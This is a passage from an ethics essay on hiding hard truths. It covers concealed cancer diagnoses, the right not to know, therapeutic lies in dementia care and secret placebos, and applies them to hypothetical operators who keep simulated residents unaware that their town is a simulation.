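In many countries, families ask the doctor to say nothing. This was common well beyond East Asia. In the 1980s, oncologists in France, Italy, Hungary, Panama and Japan estimated that fewer than 40 per cent of their colleagues used the word "cancer" with patients, though most told the family. In the Nordic countries, the figure was above 80 per cent. A decade later, Loge, Kaasa and colleagues (1996) found in *Attitudes toward informing the cancer patient* that 81 per cent of 990 Norwegian doctors preferred to give full information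 about the diagnosis.

Lulu Wang's film *The Farewell* (2019), based on her own family, follows Chinese relatives who hide a terminal diagnosis from a grandmother and stage a wedding so that everyone can see her. An uncle explains that a person's life is part of a whole, and that the family's job is to carry the burden for her. The grandmother had hidden her own husband's illness from him, so her children had fairly good reason to think she would approve. They had better evidence of her wishes than many Western relatives have when they make decisions for a parent.

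Families can also defend concealment by appealing to autonomy. A woman who has always settled important matters with her husband and sons may not want a doctor to take her aside and leave the decision to her alone. A doctor who insists on this is imposing his own idea of how an independent person should behave.

*Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (Blackhall and colleagues, 1995) reports interviews with 800 people aged 65 or over in Los Angeles. The share who thought that doctors should tell a patient about a cancer that had spread was 88 per cent among African Americans, 87 per cent among European Americans, 65 per cent among Mexican Americans and 47 per cent among Korean Americans. The last two groups were also more likely to want the family to decide about life support.

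These differences are large, but they don't much help a doctor with an individual Korean American patient, because Korean Americans are split almost evenly. Blackhall and colleagues therefore advise doctors to ask patients whether they want the information themselves or would prefer their families to handle it.

Asking the patient also matters because relatives and patients often disagree. Yun and colleagues (2004) surveyed cancer patients and relatives in South Korea and found that 96 per cent of patients thought patients should be told that their illness is terminal, compared with 77 per cent of relatives. Jiang and colleagues (2007) found a wider gap in China, where 61 per cent of patients and 34 per cent of relatives thought so. A doctor who follows the family's wishes out of respect for local culture may therefore be overruling a patient who belongs to the same culture.

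Chinese law still leaves room for concealing a diagnosis. Under the Civil Code that took effect in 2021, doctors may explain a patient's condition to close relatives rather than to the patient when telling the patient is impossible or inappropriate. The General Medical Council does not accept a relative's request as a reason to withhold information from a patient.

### Declining to know

Some people would rather not know, and they are entitled to that. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on human rights and biomedicine protects a person's wish not to be told about their own health, and the judges in *Montgomery* accepted that a patient may decline to hear about risks. James Watson, who shared the Nobel Prize for discovering the structure of DNA, had a grandmother with Alzheimer's. When scientists sequenced his genome, he asked them not to tell him about the gene that the REVEAL trial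 tested for.

Watson knew no more on that point than a patient whose doctor has hidden the same result from her. But he had chosen not to know, and he could call the next day and ask for the result because he knew that it existed and roughly what it was about. The patient knows neither of these things, so she can't ask.

A doctor who wants to respect a patient's wish not to know therefore has to ask, ideally before any test, how much she wants to hear and whether she would rather he spoke to someone else. A patient who answers, "Talk to my son," has made a decision about her own care, which she hasn't done if her son privately asks the doctor to say nothing.

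A right not to know also has limits, because other people may need the information. A man with an infectious disease can't refuse to hear about it and carry on infecting his wife.

### What people can do with the truth

Concealing a diagnosis can also take away the chance to prepare for a death. George VI had a lung operation for cancer in 1951, but nobody told him that he had cancer. When he died the following February, his daughter Elizabeth was in Kenya. Hektoen International recounts that nobody had told her how soon she might become queen.

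Ordinary people also have affairs to settle. Miklos Arato, a Californian electrical contractor with pancreatic cancer, had stated on a form that he wanted to be told the truth if he became seriously ill. His doctors did not tell him how few such patients survive. After he died, his widow sued, arguing that he would have put his business in order if he had known. In 1993 the state's supreme court found for the doctors, partly because their duty to inform him covered his medical decisions, not his finances. That may be a reasonable limit on doctors' liability, but it does not help a patient who will leave a failing business to his children.

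Knowing the truth can also affect medical decisions. CancerNetwork's *Oncologists Need to Tell Terminal Patients the Truth* quotes Thomas Smith and Karen Swisher, who complained that too many patients "are fighting a battle they cannot win" and miss good care at the end of life.

News that has no medical use can still be useful in other ways. Participants in the REVEAL trial had no drug to prevent Alzheimer's, but Zick and colleagues (2005) found that about 17 per cent of those who learned that they carried the risk variant changed their long-term care insurance within a year, compared with about 4 per cent of those who had not learned their results.

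The residents of the simulated town could use the truth to make plans. Suppose the operators have enough money to run the computer for eight more years. That is the town's prognosis, and the baker, who is taking out a fifteen-year loan to buy the shop next door, would want to know it. Residents could also object to how they are treated. They might accept that their streets are made of code but object strongly to strangers being able to watch them in the bath.

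Above all, they could ask the operators for help, since the operators decide how the town's diseases behave. A father whose little girl is dying of leukaemia begs the doctors and perhaps prays, but he doesn't ask the only people who could cure her, because he doesn't know they exist. The surgeon of 1955 could at least say that telling his patient the truth would not have shrunk the tumour. If the operators can change the town at all, they are more like a surgeon who hides both the diagnosis and the cure.

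They might answer that they have good reasons never to interfere. Perhaps they do, but the girl's father could then hear those reasons and dispute them, and he might even change their minds.

### If the truth were useless

Now suppose the residents really could do nothing. The operators have inherited a sealed program that will run safely for centuries. They can watch it and send one message, but they can't cure anyone, alter anything or receive a reply. The message would only tell the residents what their world is.

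The harm argument is strongest here. Telling would bring so little benefit that even modest distress might outweigh it, and the operators could reasonably hesitate before sending the message. They should still allow for the people who would want to know anyway, as the volunteers for the Huntington's test did, often with no treatment in prospect.

Operators should be slow to conclude that they are in this position, though. If they could grant the residents' requests but have decided to refuse them all, the truth is useless only because of that decision, just as a diagnosis would be useless in a hospital that locked up its medicines.

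### Whether the operators could foresee the harm

Buchanan's complaint about doctors applies less well to operators who can read minds. They may know the intimate facts that the surgeon lacked, such as how the baker took his father's death and what he would hate to leave unfinished. But if they have always kept the secret, they have, like Oken's doctors, almost no experience of what happens when people are told.

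They could test how the baker would react by telling a copy of him first. But the copy would be just as conscious as he is, so they would still have broken the news to someone, and they would then have to decide what to do with the copy. If the copy took the news well, deleting him would be hard to justify.

The evidence from medicine suggests that learning the truth would harm some residents more than others. A few might be in serious danger, most likely those already in despair, and the operators could delay telling them or make sure that friends were with them. That would resemble therapeutic privilege as the courts understand it, which a doctor has to justify for each patient. A prediction that the average resident would be upset for some months would not meet even that standard.

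The operators can't use the family's defence either. In the grandmother's case, people who love her know the truth, watch over her and can change their minds if she seems to suspect. In the town, no friend or relative knows the truth, and the operators don't have a family's standing to act for anyone there.

### Asking people to imagine that their lives are simulated

In an experiment for De Brigard's *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), students answered a question close to the one the operators are avoiding. They read that a stranger had told them their whole life so far had taken place inside Nozick's experience machine, because someone had plugged them in by mistake. They could return to their real life or stay connected, in which case the staff would erase their memory of the conversation.

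Of the students De Brigard told nothing about their real life, 54 per cent wanted to return to it, The Chronicle of Higher Education reported. Of those who read that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, only 13 per cent did. Of those who read that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 50 per cent did. Each group had only 24 people, so the difference between 54 and 50 per cent is one student.

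De Brigard concluded that people are attached to the life they have, whether or not it is virtual. In Nozick's original version, people imagine that they live in the real world and can plug in, and most refuse. De Brigard thinks the same preference for the status quo explains both results, and adds in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) that dislike of risk may play a part.

Later researchers have tried to work out what people are attached to. Basil Smith objected in 2011 that De Brigard's samples were too small and that leaving the machine meant losing everyone you knew. But when Smith put a similar question to a more varied group in two countries, 71 per cent chose to stay, compared with 59 per cent in De Brigard's nearest equivalent, according to Weijers's *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013).

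Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, tested the importance of relationships directly. Of 140 Americans who imagined living in the real world, 42 per cent thought the best thing for them would be to enter an experience machine permanently. In a second group, who also read that all their friends and relatives had already entered their own machines, 68 per cent thought so. People evidently find reality much less appealing when their loved ones aren't there.

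*Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) held happiness constant. Participants advised a stranger called Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and would be equally happy in either from now on. Seventy-three of 81 said he should choose reality. In an earlier version by Weijers, where the machine offered far more pleasure, a small majority had chosen the machine for him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* objects that Rowland gave participants no option to say the two lives were equally good. But Rowland had asked them to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference.

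These experiments suggest that many people care about living in the real world but will give it up for happiness or to be with people they love. The operators may find this encouraging. The residents are happy and have real people as friends, so most might well want to stay in the town.

But someone can want to stay in the town and still want to know what it is. De Brigard's students could not choose to stay and remember, because anyone who stayed also forgot, but the baker could do both. If anything, the results weaken the operators' case for secrecy, since people who would readily keep a simulated life after learning the truth about it seem unlikely to be devastated by the news. They were only imagining the choice, though, and may have been braver than they would be if it were real.

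The stranger in De Brigard's story also tells people the truth first and then lets them decide whether to forget it, which the operators have never done. No doctor can offer that choice with a diagnosis, but the operators might be able to. They could tell the residents one at a time, answer their questions, and erase the conversation for anyone who asked. The florist might accept and go home as contented as before, having at least chosen her ignorance. If the baker chose to forget and his wife chose to remember, she would have to keep deciding whether to tell him.

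## Trust, discovery and the interests of the deceiver

If the baker chose to forget and his wife did not, she would have to watch what she said for the rest of their marriage. Carers who lie to someone with dementia have the same problem, and so do a dozen colleagues and relatives. A lie can therefore do damage even when the first person to tell it had a good reason.

### Keeping a lie going

A woman with dementia asks where her mother is. One carer says her mother is at work, another says she has died, a third says they don't know, and a fourth asks whether the woman misses her. *What is Truth?*, the report of the Mental Health Foundation's inquiry into lying in dementia care, warns that such inconsistent answers can confuse and distress people and damage their relationships (Kirtley and Williamson, 2016).

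A lie also commits people who had no say in it to keeping it up. A resident in *Care That Matters*, a study of nursing homes, dressed to go out and asked where her husband was. An assistant nurse said he was at the cottage with her son, although he had died several years before. Staff told the researchers that they felt forced to go on lying when a family had hidden the truth. To be honest with this resident, they would have had to tell her that her husband was dead and that her family had kept it from her.

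Some untruths are easier to keep up than others. Murray and colleagues observed a patient who had been a ship's captain and chief engineer. Staff wrote into his care plan that everyone should call him Boss. They all did, and he responded well. Nothing on the ward was likely to contradict the name. The promise of a visitor is riskier. Kirtley and Williamson discuss telling a man that a friend is coming to tea so that he will agree to wash. They advise carers to notice whether he forgets about the friend or becomes angry and confused when nobody comes.

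Staff are unlikely to tell the same story if they never discuss it. For *The use of the truth and deception in dementia care* (2016), Turner, Eccles and colleagues interviewed 12 people who worked on general hospital wards, and none had ever talked openly with colleagues about deceiving patients. A ward sister who sometimes deceived patients would not tell other staff to do so, because each of them was accountable for their own actions. Nurses thought unqualified staff were better placed to tell patients the truth because they had more time to comfort them, while unqualified staff thought nurses should do it because they knew more about the patients.

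Untruths do not always weaken trust. Kirtley and Williamson describe a woman who accuses her daughter of taking her shoes. If the daughter finds the shoes and apologises, her mother forgives her and relaxes, but if she denies touching them, they quarrel. The example is persuasive, but it shows only a short-term benefit. It also depends on the mother not already suspecting a plot. Kirtley and Williamson note that people with paranoid beliefs often look for evidence that others are lying to them, and a carer who invents things will eventually provide it.

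When a lie goes wrong, the person deceived may not remember it long enough to complain. Murray and colleagues saw one patient become angry when a member of staff put him off, but he forgot about it in less than a minute. Staff on a ward like that can lie carelessly for years without any patient holding it against them, so someone else has to check what they say.

### Whose interest the lie serves

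*Truth and Diversion* (Tieu, 2021) discusses carers who go along with the false belief of a person with dementia and give the impression that they will do what the person asks. A carer might tell a woman who wants to go home that the taxi is on its way. Tieu defends this if the main aim is her safety and wellbeing, but is wary of it if the main aim is to benefit carers or their employer.

Tieu is right to ask about the main aim of a lie, because most successful lies also make a care worker's job easier. If the widower calms down, the care worker can get on with the medicine round, and her relief does not make the lie selfish. But she may not know which aim was the main one. Everyone Turner and colleagues interviewed said they acted in the patient's best interests.

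Murray and colleagues thought that lies told to meet the nurse's own needs were much less likely to work. In one case, when a man asked what his tablets were for, two nurses avoided telling him that some were antipsychotic medication. They said the doctor insisted on the tablets and claimed that one of the nurses had already taken hers. He refused them all. Murray and colleagues have designed a tool to help staff think about their motives and about whether they responded sincerely to the patient's feelings. But whether a lie works is a poor guide to why it was told. The assistant who pretended to fetch bread calmed the patient almost without thinking about him, and a devoted nurse can tell a lie that fails.

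A more revealing test is to imagine that the lie saved no time. If the care worker had the whole afternoon free and would sit down with the widower and a photograph album instead of telling him that his wife was at her sister's, the lie is making up for a shortage of staff. She may have no better choice on a busy evening, but her employer does, and Tieu's warning about care providers applies to a manager who saves on wages by relying on lies. A doctor considering sugar pills could similarly ask whether he would prescribe them to a patient whose visits he enjoyed.

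Most of the staff in Turner and colleagues' study said they were more likely to tell the truth if relatives were watching, often because they feared a complaint. The answers they gave when no relatives were present may still have been right, since a relative may complain about a justified lie. But a carer who changes her answer when a patient's daughter walks in should at least be able to explain the first answer to the daughter.

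### What secret placebos could do to other treatments

Kolber thinks doctors should occasionally be free to use deceptive placebos. Dahlmann, in *Accepting placebos*, quotes his argument that a rational patient might prefer deception if it brought cheap, effective relief with little risk of side effects. But Kolber also thinks the practice could harm other patients. If people know that doctors may secretly prescribe placebos, anyone who receives a pill has a reason to wonder whether it is one. Expectation adds to the effect of real drugs too, so a patient with doubts may get less relief from a real painkiller. Justman (2013), in *Deceit and transparency in Placebo Research*, makes a similar point about research volunteers, whose hopes are limited if they know they may be getting a placebo.

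A small loss of confidence among many patients could outweigh the benefit of deceiving a few. Suppose a doctor has 1,000 patients and secretly gives placebos to ten of them, who each get one more point of relief on a ten-point scale than an honest placebo would have given them, or ten points in total. If word gets round and each of the other 990 patients loses a fiftieth of a point of relief, they lose nearly 20 points in total. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a doctor who thinks only about the patient in front of him will underestimate the harm, because his own lie hardly changes what the public believes, and most of the people harmed by widespread deception are other doctors' patients.

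The loss of trust may be small in practice. Doctors have repeatedly admitted in published surveys to prescribing placebos, and people still take their tablets. But perhaps few patients read the surveys, in which case the practice survives because they don't know about it.

A patient who finds out that she herself was given a placebo has a more direct reason for doubt. The AMA warns that secret placebos may undermine trust and lead to medical harm. The woman with back pain, for example, might ignore her doctor the next time he prescribes something she needs. Dahlmann asks whether a doctor whose placebo has worked should eventually tell the patient. She may lose the relief if he does, but otherwise he has to keep up the deception at every repeat prescription.

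### Dainton's self-interest argument

Dainton describes a similar problem for societies that permit simulations. He imagines ten people in separate rooms, each watching a soap opera. One film has real actors and the other nine are computer-generated, but all ten look identical. Going by the pictures alone, each viewer has a one in ten chance of watching real actors. If there were about ten times as many simulated lives as real ones, the odds that anyone's life was real would be about as low. Dainton suggests that people who understood this might tightly restrict simulations for their own peace of mind, since otherwise they could not rule out being simulated themselves.

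He doubts they would. The public would want lifelike simulations for entertainment, and powerful companies would want to sell them. Most people would not take the argument seriously until they had tried the technology, and by then billions of simulations would already exist. A ban would also have to last forever, and nobody could be sure that future governments would keep it.

Kolber and Dainton both describe people who permit a hidden practice and then cannot be sure that it isn't happening to them. A hospital that bans secret placebos changes the treatment its patients receive, but a ban on simulations cannot change whether the people who vote for it already live in one. At best, the ban gives them some evidence that civilisations like theirs do not run simulations.

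A less drastic rule would permit simulations as long as the operators told the inhabitants. If every operator obeyed it, anyone who had not been told could conclude that their world was not simulated. People could still have most of the entertainment they wanted, though a holidaymaker who chose to forget that she was in a simulation would draw the wrong conclusion for a few days. This rule would also have to last and bind operators everywhere. If the simulated town's council passed such a law for its own computers, the florist might feel reassured, but the law would not bind the operators running her world.

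The argument gives people a reason not to make secret simulations normal, but it gives the town's operators very little reason to tell the residents, because one town of 10,000 barely changes anyone's odds.

### What guidance asks for before a lie

FutureLearn's *Guidelines on therapeutic lying* reproduces twelve guidelines for paid carers that Ian James and colleagues published in 2006. Under these guidelines, a lie must be in the best interests of the person with dementia, for instance because it eases distress. Before telling it, staff should assess the person's mental capacity, obtain the family's consent and weigh the harms and benefits for that individual. Once they agree on a lie, they should all use it consistently and record it. They should also write down when they must not lie, and managers should train them in alternatives to lying and support those who follow the rules.

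The Mental Health Foundation's inquiry was stricter about the lies themselves. Its panel of 21 people, two of whom had dementia, met ten times between 2014 and 2016. The panel thought carers should start a lie of their own only in extreme circumstances, to prevent physical or psychological harm. If someone who lacks capacity keeps refusing necessary care, staff may use a lie as a last resort, ideally after meeting with the family about the person's best interests. If the person has capacity, staff must respect the refusal and may not use an untruth to change it. The panel also wanted carers to try the truth again later, even if it had caused distress before.

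But the panel's definition of a lie leaves a large gap. In Kirtley and Williamson's example, Nora asks whether her dead husband John is still at work. Under the definition, a carer who replies that it is only half past two, so that makes sense, and that John is a hard worker, is "going along with" her. A carer who tells her, unprompted, that John is at work is lying. Nora ends up with the same false belief in both cases. If a care home applies the strict rules only to the second carer, the rules won't cover most of the deception there.

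More recently, Pritchard (2024), in *Using therapeutic lies*, advised nurses on how to use such lies while protecting the person's best interests. But the Institute of Public Health in Ireland's *Therapeutic lying and approaches to dementia care in Ireland* found that existing professional codes never allow staff to lie to patients, although health professionals, unpaid carers and people with dementia all accept it in some circumstances. A nurse working under such a code can hardly record a lie in the notes, since she would be recording her own misconduct. A complete ban may therefore leave lies less supervised than a rule that permits a few.

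Abdool (2015), in *The Ethics of Deception in Caregiving*, reports that staff secretly give medicine to 11 per cent of nursing home patients and hide it in the food or drink of 17 per cent of patients in special dementia units. Abdool warns that poor documentation already leaves these patients open to abuse.

### Bok's publicity test

Bok distrusts liars' judgement of their own lies. She would have them consult their consciences and then people they trust, but for her the decisive test is whether they could defend the lie to a reasonable public that includes people who might be lied to. Asking colleagues is not enough, because they may have the same bias. The surgeon of 1955 could have asked everyone in his hospital, and nearly all of them would have agreed with him.

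The public needs to know that the practice exists but doesn't need to know about each lie. Drivers know that the police use unmarked cars, but not which cars they are. A care home could print its policy on therapeutic lies in its brochure, and the lies would still work on a resident who could not remember reading it. Families could object to the policy or choose another home, and people in the early stages of dementia could say whether they would accept it for themselves.

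Concealed diagnoses do much worse on this test. If everybody knew that surgeons called inoperable cancers ulcers, the lie would stop comforting people with cancer. A true diagnosis of an ulcer would also frighten patients, and their surgeons would have no way to reassure them.

### Discovery in the simulated town

The town's operators have to keep many details consistent. If the amateur physicist's niece repeats his experiment at school, the operators have to alter her readings to match his, and then alter the readings of the science teacher who checks them both. They also have to keep their own staff quiet. A technician who joins the project in its ninth year inherits the secret, much as the assistant nurse inherited the story about the cottage.

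If the operators can alter memories, though, they need not fear discovery. If the physicist catches them in a lie, they can erase his memory of it. Emma's developers had the same power over her. A care worker who invents a story for a widower has some reason to be careful, because she knows that his daughter visits on Sundays and may ask about it. Even if a patient on a dementia ward forgets a bad lie, colleagues and relatives can remember it, whereas in the town only the people who told the lie would remember it. Erasing the physicist's discovery also erases his anger, which would have been evidence to the operators that they had made a mistake.

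The operators' motives may also change over time. They may have kept quiet at first because they feared that the truth would upset the residents. After thirty years, they would also have to explain all the false answers and erased days, and they might keep the secret mainly to avoid doing so. To find out, they could ask themselves whether they would tell the residents if they were sure that nobody would blame them.

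If the secret leaked outside the town, other digital minds might suffer. Suppose a different company runs a simulated city whose inhabitants know what they are. If those inhabitants heard about the town, they would wonder what their own operators had left out, and even completely honest operators would find it hard to prove they had left out nothing.

### Who could check the operators

The operators could pass part of Bok's test by explaining their policy to people outside the town, who could debate it. But they cannot consult the residents, the people being deceived, without revealing the deception. Outsiders would have to imagine being in the residents' place, and Dainton's argument gives them a reason to do so carefully, since they might be in the same position themselves.

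Chomanski assumes that people with power over emulated minds will often be selfish or ignorant, and looks for institutions that could protect those minds anyway. A government could license the people who create them, inspect their work and punish abuse. Chomanski objects that the licensers and inspectors would be just as fallible as the creators. He cites studies in which mandatory reporting and child protection investigations made no difference to children's wellbeing. Inspectors may therefore achieve little in most cases, but that doesn't justify doing without them, because they might still stop the worst abuses.

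Chomanski prefers to keep emulated people safe through competition. They could earn money and pay agencies to protect them, and switch agencies if they were unhappy. Or they could choose their citizenship, so that governments had to treat them well to get their taxes. But the baker cannot hire anyone to guard the program he runs on if the operators keep it secret from him.

For emulated animals, which cannot sign contracts, Chomanski suggests letting outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. This could work for the town even while its residents knew nothing, although it would give 10,000 capable adults the same legal protection as emulated animals. The outsiders would first have to find the town. Chomanski thinks a secret project would be hard to hide because of the staff and resources it would need, and that protection agencies might look for signs such as unusual energy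 use.

The panel's rules for dementia care would forbid most of the operators' deception, because the residents have the capacity to decide for themselves. If the operators continued anyway, they should at least keep a record, which they cannot edit, of every false answer, altered reading and erased memory, and give it to an outsider with the power to stop them.

### One rule for 10,000 people

Most therapeutic lies concern one person, and a carer who lies to the widower can still be honest with the man in the next room. The operators, however, may want a single policy for everyone. Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 residents would want to know the truth, and all 6,000 ask. Suppose also that the truth would gravely harm 500 residents, 300 of whom are among those 6,000.

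| Rule | Wanted the truth and got it | Gravely harmed | Heard it without wanting to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Telling those who ask, if they keep it to themselves | 6,000 | 300 | 0 |
| Telling those who ask, if they tell everyone else | 6,000 | 500 | 4,000 |

Telling no one prevents all the grave harm, but it also keeps the truth from 5,700 people who want it and could cope with it. James and colleagues advise carers to weigh each lie for each person, so a care home that lied to all its residents because one in twenty could not bear the truth would be ignoring that advice.

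If the operators tell only those who ask, they can talk to people one at a time. They could warn the 300 at risk that the answer may be very hard to live with, suggest waiting, and make sure a friend is nearby. The other 200 are safe only until someone else tells them, and the 6,000 people who have just learned that their world is a simulation will talk about it. The last row of the table is therefore the most realistic, and the operators should plan for everyone to find out.

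They also cannot assume that everyone who wants to know will ask. If only 40 of the 6,000 residents have ever asked the librarian whether the world is a simulation, answering them honestly would leave the other 5,960 uninformed, at least until the news spread. Most of the others have not asked because nothing has ever made them wonder.

The right choice depends on what the grave harm is and whether the operators can reduce it. If it is a year of misery for 500 people, that is a reason to break the news gently, but not to keep it from everyone permanently. If it is suicide, the operators should delay the news while they work out how to protect the people at risk, and set a date to review the delay with someone outside the project. If nothing they tried reduced the risk, silence might be the better rule, but they would have to keep looking for a way to tell people safely.
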